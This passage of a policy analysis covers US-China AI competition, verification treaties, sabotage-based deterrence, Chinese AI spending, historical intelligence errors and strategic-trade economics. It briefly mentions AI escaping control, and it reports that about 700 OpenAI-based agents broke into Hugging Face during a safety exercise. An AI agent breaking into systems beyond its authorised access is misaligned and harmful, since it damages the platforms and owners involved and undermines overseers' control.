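AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, distinguish two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. With the lesser kind, a state could overwhelm its rivals, for example by using a cyberweapon to destroy their power grids and other infrastructure, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. With the greater kind, which they call a strategic monopoly, the state could remove that deterrent by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by shooting down whatever survived a first strike. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect superintelligence to speed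 up all military research, so the leader would not have to rely on any one weapon.

A small lead could also grow if AI took over AI research. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its models start doing the research, and progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the second lab reaches the same point, the first is ahead by work that would once have taken 30 months. The leader might then make its position permanent by sabotaging everyone else, or by using AI surveillance to prevent resistance.

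Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI could defeat a state that had only today's. They doubt that it could defeat a state one step behind. If AI progress consists of many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and getting 15 levels ahead is hard for several reasons:

- Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, while followers can steal the leader's model or train their own on its answers.
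- Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help to make them.
- A rival that saw itself falling far behind could sabotage the leader's data centres.
- AI that improved itself very quickly would be harder to control, and if it escaped control, no state would have the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman call none of these reasons conclusive. AI that discovers better algorithms might not run into diminishing returns from chips and data, and cyberweapons, unlike drones, don't need factories. A strategic monopoly is more doubtful, because nuclear deterrence can survive a very successful attack. A state that destroyed 95 percent of an enemy's 300 warheads would still face 15. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would not risk losing even one major city in a war it expected to win. The leader would therefore need near-perfect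 weapons and near-perfect confidence in them, but would have little chance to test them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, and the payoff for a mutual race falls from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. They say that racing is no longer a dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse than holding back (3 against 3 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races). The revised payoffs alone therefore give a state no reason to hold back.

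Their case therefore also depends on a state's restraint making its rival less likely to race. They warn against relying on their exact numbers, but under those numbers, restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 percent to below 60 percent. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

### A verified agreement

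An agreement could have that effect without covering all AI. Katzke and Futerman would ban only projects to build superintelligence. A state that signed could still spend as much as it liked on factory robots, medical software and most other AI, and would have to accept its rival doing the same. It would have to give up its most ambitious training runs and let its rival learn enough about its largest data centres to verify this. A government could still fund a leading lab, but not to build a model above the agreed limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest weaker rules, such as compulsory safety tests, which would let both states keep developing frontier models.

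Arms control often fails because inspectors see either too little for the two sides to trust each other or so much that an inspection may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman borrow this idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy depends on a machine that does not yet exist.

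The main objection is that a state could cheat too easily and too fast for anyone to stop it. The same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, and satellite photographs can't reveal which they are doing. A rival that kept investing lawfully would gain more capacity that it could divert, and it could describe any suspicious training run as commercial. The model might be finished before the other side had proof, and if it gave the rival decisive power, no punishment would matter.

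Cheating would also get easier over time. If each year better algorithms halved the number of chips needed, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years. A state might split the run between several sites. And a free press and whistleblowers would probably expose an American violation sooner than a Chinese one, so the treaty could restrain the United States more than China.

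Katzke and Futerman reply that a state has no reason to cheat if it thinks a race would be disastrous and trusts its rival to hold back. That is true in a coordination game, but a leader who thinks the risk of disaster is 1 percent and the prize is world power would still have a reason to cheat.

Their second, more practical reply is that inspectors could supplement satellites with outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips, each of which adds to the chance of detection. Suppose the combined checks have a 15 percent chance of exposing a secret project in any month. They would have an 86 percent chance of catching a year-long project before it finishes, but only a 39 percent chance of catching one that takes three months. How long a breakout takes can therefore matter more than how good any single inspection is.

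A state caught cheating has also not necessarily won. If the honest state has kept its chips and engineers, it can resume its own work, and the cheater has gained a head start of perhaps a few months. Whether a lead that short would be decisive is the same disagreement as before. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is sufficiently afraid of losing control should hold back even then.

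The objection about better algorithms has no good answer. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder. The signatories would have to keep lowering the limit until inspectors were checking machines that ordinary businesses use. A treaty is therefore more plausible as a way to gain several years than as a permanent ban.

Someone would also have to enforce restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but admit that concrete proposals are scarce. Katzke and Futerman think fear of the resulting conflict might be enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they quote, wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

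### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats of this kind could keep the peace without a treaty. Like Katzke and Futerman, they predict that a state will try to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first, but they expect this prospect to deter states from making the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bid for dominance would first face covert interference with its training runs, then perhaps open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strikes on its data centres. They think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, governments would tell each other in advance what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

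A state that adopts this strategy has to watch its rival's most advanced projects, have ways to disable them, and accept that the rival can do the same to its own. It does not have to match the rival's spending, but it would not necessarily save money, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want investment in American chip factories and military AI. That money would not pay for a leading lab to sprint to superintelligence, because the threats are meant to prevent such a sprint.

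This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's proposal to guard the labs like military bases. The better a government protects a lab from hackers and saboteurs, the more its rival has to rely on missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think relying on missiles would be very unstable, because one side could wrongly conclude that a data centre was training a superintelligence and attack it. Cyberattacks may also be a weaker threat than the strategy assumes. They note that even in wars, states with strong cyber forces have seldom severely damaged a chosen target with a cyberattack.

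The threshold for an attack is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because no event as recognisable as a nuclear strike marks the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. For deterrence to work, both governments have to agree roughly where that point is and believe that crossing it will bring an attack. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously may cross it without noticing. Better algorithms would also weaken deterrence, as they would a treaty, by gradually making large data centres less necessary and leaving saboteurs with fewer obvious targets.

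Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence could be worth trying if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead seemed close, because it might buy time for safety research. They can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

### Riding out the rival's lead

A third alternative is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's military AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper. Their strategy requires neither the rival's consent nor the means to wreck its computers. They want to avoid disaster whoever leads the race, rather than to win or slow it. They draw on the Cold War, when, for example, missiles that could survive a first strike made such a strike less tempting.

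Under this strategy, a state whose rival doubles its investment would ask what new attacks that money might make possible, and pay for defences against them. It might repair old software in hospitals, buy spare equipment for the power grid, or keep backup data centres. A leading lab could win some of that work if its models were good at finding software flaws, but being ahead of China would not in itself entitle it to support.

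Resilience also reduces the incentive to race. In the RAND model, it would raise *B*, the payoff to the state that comes second. Most of the spending on resilience would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, because criminals also attack hospitals.

The strategy works best if a lead is valuable but not decisive. If superintelligence could produce several unfamiliar weapons within months, defences against the known ones might not be enough. The strategy also lets the labs continue at full speed, so it does little to prevent a loss of control, though it might limit the damage. A state could combine this approach with a treaty, and would then have less to fear if the other side cheated.

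### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a small step towards managing the risks together. On 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

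An incident channel could be useful under any of the three strategies, since it would let one government explain an accident before the other took it for an attack. A relevant case occurred in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

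The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models as well. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

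Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As far as the public record shows, neither government had announced by late November that the promised round of the dialogue had taken place.

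None of this limits what either country may build or spend, and neither government has agreed to inspections. Sharing test methods could help them design checks later, but it would not reveal a secret training run. The competition also continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Four days later, describing the military agreement, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

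Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

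## What is known about the rival's investment

Estimates of China's spending on AI in 2025 range from $12 billion to nearly $100 billion, mostly because they count different things.

### How much China spends

The lowest estimate covers private investment in AI companies. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts it at $12.4 billion in China in 2025 and $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times as much. The Chinese figure evidently leaves out a lot. The e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. According to The Next Web (2026), HAI also warns that its number "likely understates" Chinese spending because Beijing pays for AI partly through investment funds that don't appear in private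 databases.

Capital spending, meaning money for data centres, chips and other equipment, is a broader measure. Bank of America expected China to spend between $84 billion and $98 billion on AI in 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend an average of $94 billion each that year, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Not all of that was for AI, but on average each company's budget was about as large as the forecast for all of China.

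The Chinese state spends far more on AI than the American government does, although American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year. That isn't strictly comparable with Bank of America's $56 billion, which covers equipment, and public records would miss classified work, but the difference is too large for definitions to explain.

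In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a new Chinese plan, citing people familiar with the discussions. The state would spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, paying mainly with government bonds and state investment funds. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites. The plan averages $59 billion a year, about 8 percent of the $725 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend on AI in 2026.

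| What the figure counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Capital spending, 2025 | $84–98 billion on AI, government and companies together | About $282 billion on everything, by three companies |
| Government money | $56 billion of AI capital spending in 2025 | $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over 12 years |
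| Latest plans | $59 billion a year from the state for data centres (draft) | $725 billion from companies in 2026 |

On every available measure, total American investment in AI, government and private combined, is several times larger than China's. The total matters most for judging whether China is about to overtake American labs. The United States appears to be losing badly if only government budgets are counted, and to have no rival if only private investment is counted.

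It is harder to say which Chinese institutions the money comes from. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) gives figures for the main sources, but most of them cover much more than AI:

- Beijing's 2025 budget report set aside 1.24 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) for all science and technology.
- Among local governments, Shenzhen created a fund of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for AI and robotics.
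- Small technology companies owed banks, most of them state-controlled, 3.27 trillion yuan ($450 billion) at the end of 2024. These are loans that the companies have to repay.
- Researchers at Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three national telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan ($68 billion) in AI in 2025.

The Renmin figure is almost three times what Bank of America expected from internet companies. Part of the reason must be the telecoms operators, which are commercial companies that the state controls. Analysts can report very different splits of the same spending depending on whether they count these operators as companies or as government.

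### What the totals hide

The data-centre plan was still in early discussions when Bloomberg reported it, and the state had not yet spent any of the money. The total excludes private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Including the planned work on the power grid raises it to at least $735 billion, two and a half times the figure without that work. A speaker in Washington could therefore quote either figure for the same draft plan.

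China's guidance funds cause more confusion. In a guidance fund, the government puts in some of the money and uses it to attract the rest from local governments, state companies and private investors. Suppose the central government contributes 100 billion yuan, local governments 300 billion and private investors 600 billion. Newspapers report a trillion-yuan state fund, though the central government has paid a tenth of it. If the local governments also announce their 300 billion as part of their own AI programmes, an analyst who adds up the announcements counts it twice. The trillion-yuan fund that American advocates of matching often cite is a guidance fund. Chinese officials said its purpose was to draw in "nearly one trillion yuan in regional and private capital", so the trillion is a target for contributions from others.

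Dollar figures can understate Chinese investment because labour, construction and components cost less in China. Harris and Harris's adjustment for these lower prices raises Chinese sums by about 80 percent. It increases the state plan from $59 billion a year to about $107 billion, which is still only 15 percent of what the American companies planned for 2026.

That adjustment is probably too generous, because lower Chinese wages don't make advanced chips cheap. Suppose an American data centre costs $100 million, of which $60 million is for chips. If everything else costs half as much in China, it comes to $20 million instead of $40 million. But if a Chinese company needs $90 million worth of domestic chips to do the same work, its data centre costs $110 million.

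Domestic chips are expensive, and more money can't quickly change that. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, explains that export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories instead repeat the printing steps on older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. Beijing has also told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic chips, according to Reuters.

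Some of the money also pays for computers that stand idle. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the new plan is meant to send work to under-used data centres and stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned ones. Spending figures can understate, as well as overstate, the computing power available to Chinese companies. UA.News reports that these companies have used Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

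### The state fund and DeepSeek

A funding round at DeepSeek shows how far reports of state money can differ from the result. DeepSeek is a lab in Hangzhou whose cheap, capable models alarmed American investors in early 2025. It had long refused outside investment and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026, The Wire China reported that a state body, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was finalising talks to invest in DeepSeek. Some had also speculated that China's much larger state chip fund would lead the round.

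DeepSeek's founder, Liang, led the funding round himself. He put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, which would let him keep control of the company's direction, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the round and a tenth of what Tencent paid, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026). A month later, the Chinese company registry showed that the fund held about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

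These numbers are consistent with a separate stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* uses that filing to put DeepSeek's value at about 351 billion yuan, and 0.28 percent of that is just under 1 billion yuan.

DeepSeek then raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in a second round in the autumn. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* names Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the biggest investors, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested, so the state's 2 percent share of the first round is a poor guide to its share of the second.

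Beijing also has more power over DeepSeek than share ownership suggests. DeepSeek has been preparing to list on a Shanghai stock exchange, which requires approval from state regulators, and it is subject to Chinese law whoever owns it. But the first funding round rules out the simpler story that the Chinese state had chosen DeepSeek as its champion and was paying for its growth.

### What the money is for

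Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want AI to raise productivity in many industries, and national programmes since 2017 have aimed to bring it into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. The spending plans mostly fit this description. The proposed data-centre network is partly for health care, transport and city management, and the latest five-year plan prioritises robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that the story of a race to AGI is misleading because only American companies are racing. MERICS, a German research institute on China, sees self-reliance as the other main theme, and cites a report that Beijing plans up to €60 billion in support for chip companies.

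Some Chinese companies want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the company's eventual aim was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told new investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. Both companies have some of the country's best engineers, but both men also had business reasons to talk this way, since Wu sells cloud computing and Liang was raising money. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, which is less than Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

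In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot, so translators can make the same sentence sound like a bid for superintelligence or a plan for better software. The government also supports a research institute in Beijing devoted to general AI. This is much less than a national crash programme, but it shows that some officials take the goal seriously.

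China's shortage of chips could explain its choice of goals. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to limited computing power and capital. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips might also promote factory robots in the meantime. If so, its priorities could change once its chip factories caught up. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years (a wafer is the silicon disc from which factories cut chips). Present policy is therefore better evidence about the next year or two than about 2030.

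China's investment could also threaten American interests even if China has no interest in AGI. Chan notes that the Chinese military has long sought AI for both attack and defence. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that Chinese factories using cheap open models will generate industrial data that American competitors lack. Export controls on the best chips might not prevent this, because such models need less computing power. A subsidy for an American lab's next frontier model would also do little to prevent it.

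A more hawkish witness at Chan's hearing, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, said that China aims to overtake the United States by 2030 and steals American technology to do it. But he also called China a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceed its abilities, and he listed weaknesses in capital, talent and chips. His testimony supports guarding secrets more than it supports spending more.

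### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have misjudged rivals' programmes before, as in two American cases. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, because two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany.

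In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Their project cost about 8 million reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion.

Even a small chance of a German bomb justified the Manhattan Project, because such a bomb could have decided the war and the project cost less than 1 percent of US war spending. It is more troubling that the project continued after November 1944, when Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterward, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Fear of Germany had started the project, but by then it had factories, staff and purposes of its own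 that kept it going without that fear.

The missile gap was a worse intelligence error. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was ahead.

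The United States had begun responding long before it corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles. In early 1958 President Eisenhower asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defence funding, much of it for missiles, bombers and warning systems. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Nobody can say exactly how many of them were built because of the false estimate, since the country would have built some anyway. The Soviet Union meanwhile expanded its own force.

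The analysts had mostly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but Soviet leaders at first chose to build far fewer. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Analysts of China's AI effort can go wrong in the same two ways. They may treat what a trillion-yuan fund could pay for as what it has paid for, or believe a provincial official or chief executive who has reasons to exaggerate.

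Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An official who remembers only the missile gap could underestimate China in the same way. The missile gap estimates were corrected in 1961 by better evidence, which general skepticism would not have provided.

### Claims from people who would receive the money

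In the missile-gap years, the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers usually came from the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower estimates. The services weren't necessarily lying, because when evidence is thin, people who benefit when a threat looks large can sincerely believe that it is.

AI companies are in a similar position. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House's science office that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". High-Flyer's role and the small state share in the first funding round are evidence against the idea that the government was paying for DeepSeek, though the company may have had indirect help such as tax breaks. Control is harder to judge, since the Chinese state can put pressure on any company in its territory. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s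 AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in February 2026 that American technology companies should "worry a little bit" about Chinese subsidies. His claim is milder and, given the figures for government spending, fair, though Microsoft's own yearly investment is comparable to the total forecast for China.

In the same month, Altman said Chinese companies were near the frontier in some areas and still behind in others. OpenAI was then trying to close a $100 billion funding round, so he had reason to play down Chinese competition to investors, and more reason to stress it to governments. A claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, so Mahmood's admission that China lacks capital, talent and chips is stronger evidence than the same statement from someone who opposes an American response.

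Officials should ask labs for evidence that others can check. A lab may have learned something real about Chinese progress, for example by catching a Chinese company copying its models' answers. Anthropic has published a report on such copying, and OpenAI and Google have documented similar cases. Officials can examine those records, but they could check the rumour Altman offered in 2017 only by looking for the programme themselves.

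### Signs of a state programme aimed at AGI

China's effort to make its own chips, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", gives some idea of what a state crash programme looks like. Huawei coordinates factories and equipment makers, the government promises "extraordinary measures" in its five-year plan, and a lab in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China can't buy. Reuters reported on the prototype, so outsiders can discover a large Chinese project, though in this case they did so only after it had produced something.

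A comparable project for AGI would probably leave several kinds of evidence:

- The government would reserve a few very large training sites for one project. The draft plan instead describes hubs across the country that many users share.
- Officials would take scarce chips from other companies and give them to one lab, even at a cost to industries that Beijing wants to modernise.
- Leading researchers would stop publishing, disappear from conferences and move to guarded sites. DeepSeek has so far continued to release open models.
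- The state would gain command of a lab, through a majority of votes, a party official in charge or a direct order to build AGI.

None of these signs would be conclusive. American labs also stopped publishing much of their best work, for commercial reasons. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has such a programme, and then learns that DeepSeek has stopped releasing its models. If the official thinks the chance of DeepSeek doing this is 60 percent with a programme and 20 percent without one, the estimate should rise to 25 percent. A second sign of equal strength, such as the state moving chips from Alibaba to DeepSeek, would raise it to 50 percent, above the 36 percent threshold for racing in the RAND example. The second sign adds this much only if it is independent of the first. If DeepSeek had closed its models and bought Alibaba's chips as part of one ordinary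 business deal, the purchase should raise the estimate little further.

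## Whether a foreign subsidy justifies a domestic one in economic theory

The United States would not necessarily gain by subsidising its AI labs, even if China were proven to subsidise its own. Trade economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, often with the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus in mind. Most of their models include only effects on a country's income, so economists can use them to test the economic case for matching a rival's subsidy separately from the security case.

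### How a subsidy can raise national income

James Brander and Barbara Spencer published the best-known model in 1985, and *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander 1995) surveys the work that followed. In the model, two firms from different countries make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision, and the price then adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition.

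Suppose the price minus the unit cost equals 100 minus total output. If the rival makes *y* units, the home firm maximizes its profit by making (100 − *y*)/2. With no subsidies, each firm makes 33⅓ units, earns 33⅓ on each unit, and brings its country about 1,111.

The home firm would do better if it could convince its rival that it was going to make 50 units. The rival's best reply would be to make only 25, and the home firm would earn 1,250. But the rival has no reason to believe the threat. If the rival kept making 33⅓ units, the home firm would earn only 833 by making 50, so it would cut its output.

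A subsidy of 25 per unit makes the threat believable, because producing 50 units is then the home firm's most profitable choice. Its profit rises to 2,500, of which taxpayers paid 1,250. The country is left with 1,250, 139 more than before, and the rival country's income falls to 625. Economists call this profit-shifting, because the home country gains at the foreign firm's expense.

If the rival state pays *r* per unit and the home state pays *s*, the home country's income after paying for the subsidy is

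(100 + 2*s* − *r*)(100 − *s* − *r*)/9.

The subsidy that makes this as large as possible is (100 − *r*)/4.

| Rival's subsidy | Home income with no subsidy | Home income with the best subsidy | Home income with full matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 1,250 (subsidy of 25) | 1,111 |
| 20 | 711 | 800 (subsidy of 20) | 800 |
| 25 | 625 | 703 (subsidy of 18.75) | 694 |
| 40 | 400 | 450 (subsidy of 15) | 311 |

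In this model, a foreign subsidy weakens the case for a domestic one. The home state gains 139 by subsidising when its rival offers no subsidy, but only 78 when its rival offers 25. The rival's subsidy lowers the profit on each unit, so the home firm gains less by selling more. Some subsidy is still worthwhile, but the best amount falls as the rival's subsidy rises. Matching a subsidy of 25 is only slightly worse than the best response, but matching one of 40 is worse than offering no subsidy.

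If both states choose their best replies, each pays 20 and ends up with 800. Each would have 1,111 if neither paid, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A state can't escape it by giving up its subsidy unilaterally, because its rival would then raise its own from 20 to 25. But a threat to retaliate could sustain an agreement not to subsidise. A state that broke the agreement would gain 139 until the other responded, then lose 311 in every later round. World Trade Organization rules already prohibit export subsidies, though governments have more room to subsidise research.

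When both states pay a subsidy of 20, buyers in the third country gain 978, more than the 622 the two states lose together. If each state's own citizens made up a third of the buyers, both states would come out slightly ahead. The gain to buyers could justify making AI cheaper at home, with or without a foreign subsidy.

### How easily the gain disappears

The example assumes that a dollar of tax costs the country the same as a dollar of profit earns it. But taxes discourage work and investment, and Brander cites estimates that raising a public dollar costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the best subsidy in the example falls from 25 to about 8, and the national gain falls from 139 to 22. At $1.33, the best subsidy is zero, and above that the best policy is to tax the firm.

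Profits that go to foreign shareholders don't add to national income either. If foreigners own a quarter of the home firm, the best subsidy is again zero. The two problems add up, so if raising a dollar of public money costs the economy $1.20, foreign ownership of 10 percent is enough to remove the case for a subsidy.

The number of firms matters even more. With five identical firms on each side, the best subsidy is 1.67 per unit instead of 25, because each home firm takes customers from the other four as well as from foreigners. With five home firms and four foreign ones, the best subsidy is zero. Whether the state pays one home firm or all of them makes no difference in this model, as long as all stay in business, because the country's income depends only on their combined output.

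A cost advantage is one argument for favouring the leader. If the home firm's cost is 10 lower than its rival's, the best subsidy in the two-firm example rises from 25 to 30. If its cost is 10 higher, the best subsidy falls to 20. Brander concludes that firms that need help to compete are the least attractive to subsidise. Among several home firms, the state also gains by moving production to the one with the lowest costs. An official would have to know which lab has the lowest costs, and it may not be the one with the best model.

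Labs also compete for the same scarce inputs. Brander describes a model by Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman in which several export industries need scientists and the country has a fixed number of them. When one firm expands, another has to shrink, so if the industries are alike, a subsidy to all of them achieves nothing. The result changes if scientists can move between countries. In another model Brander cites, by David Ulph and Alan Winters, research subsidies are attractive partly because they draw scientists from abroad. Visas might bring in the same people at much lower cost.

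Finally, the government must commit to the subsidy before the firms decide, because the subsidy works by changing what the rival expects. If the home firm moves first, it can exploit the government's willingness to help. In a model by Calvin Carmichael, the home firm raises its price because it knows the government will offset the increase with a subsidy, and the country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme. A lab that announces an enormous building plan and then asks for a loan guarantee has put the government in a similar position.

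### When firms compete on price

Eaton and Grossman's *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986) showed that the policy can reverse if firms choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose each firm sells 100 units minus its own price plus half its rival's price, with prices again measured above cost. Without any policy, each firm charges 66⅔ and earns 4,444.

| Home government's policy | Home price | Foreign price | Home income | Foreign income |
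|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Subsidy of 10 per unit | 61.3 | 65.3 | 4,375 | 4,268 |
| Tax of 10 per unit | 72 | 68 | 4,464 | 4,624 |

When firms compete on price, the subsidy makes the home firm cut its price and the foreign firm follows, so both countries lose. In the quantity model, by contrast, the subsidy makes the foreign firm produce less. Under price competition, the tax commits the home firm to a higher price, which lets the foreign firm charge more too. Both countries gain, though the foreign one gains more.

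Bian, Head and Orr point out that officials cannot directly observe which kind of competition an industry has. A government that guesses wrong could subsidise a firm it should tax.

The case for research subsidies depends less on whether firms compete on quantity or price. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models firms that spend on research before they compete for customers. In the model, a state gains by subsidising research that lowers its firm's costs, because the foreign firm then does less research. Brander reports that Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger later found that research has this effect on the rival under either kind of competition. Their result applies when research lowers expected costs without making them more uncertain. AI research often makes the outcome more uncertain too, since one expensive training run may fail and another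 may produce a breakthrough.

### Entry and learning

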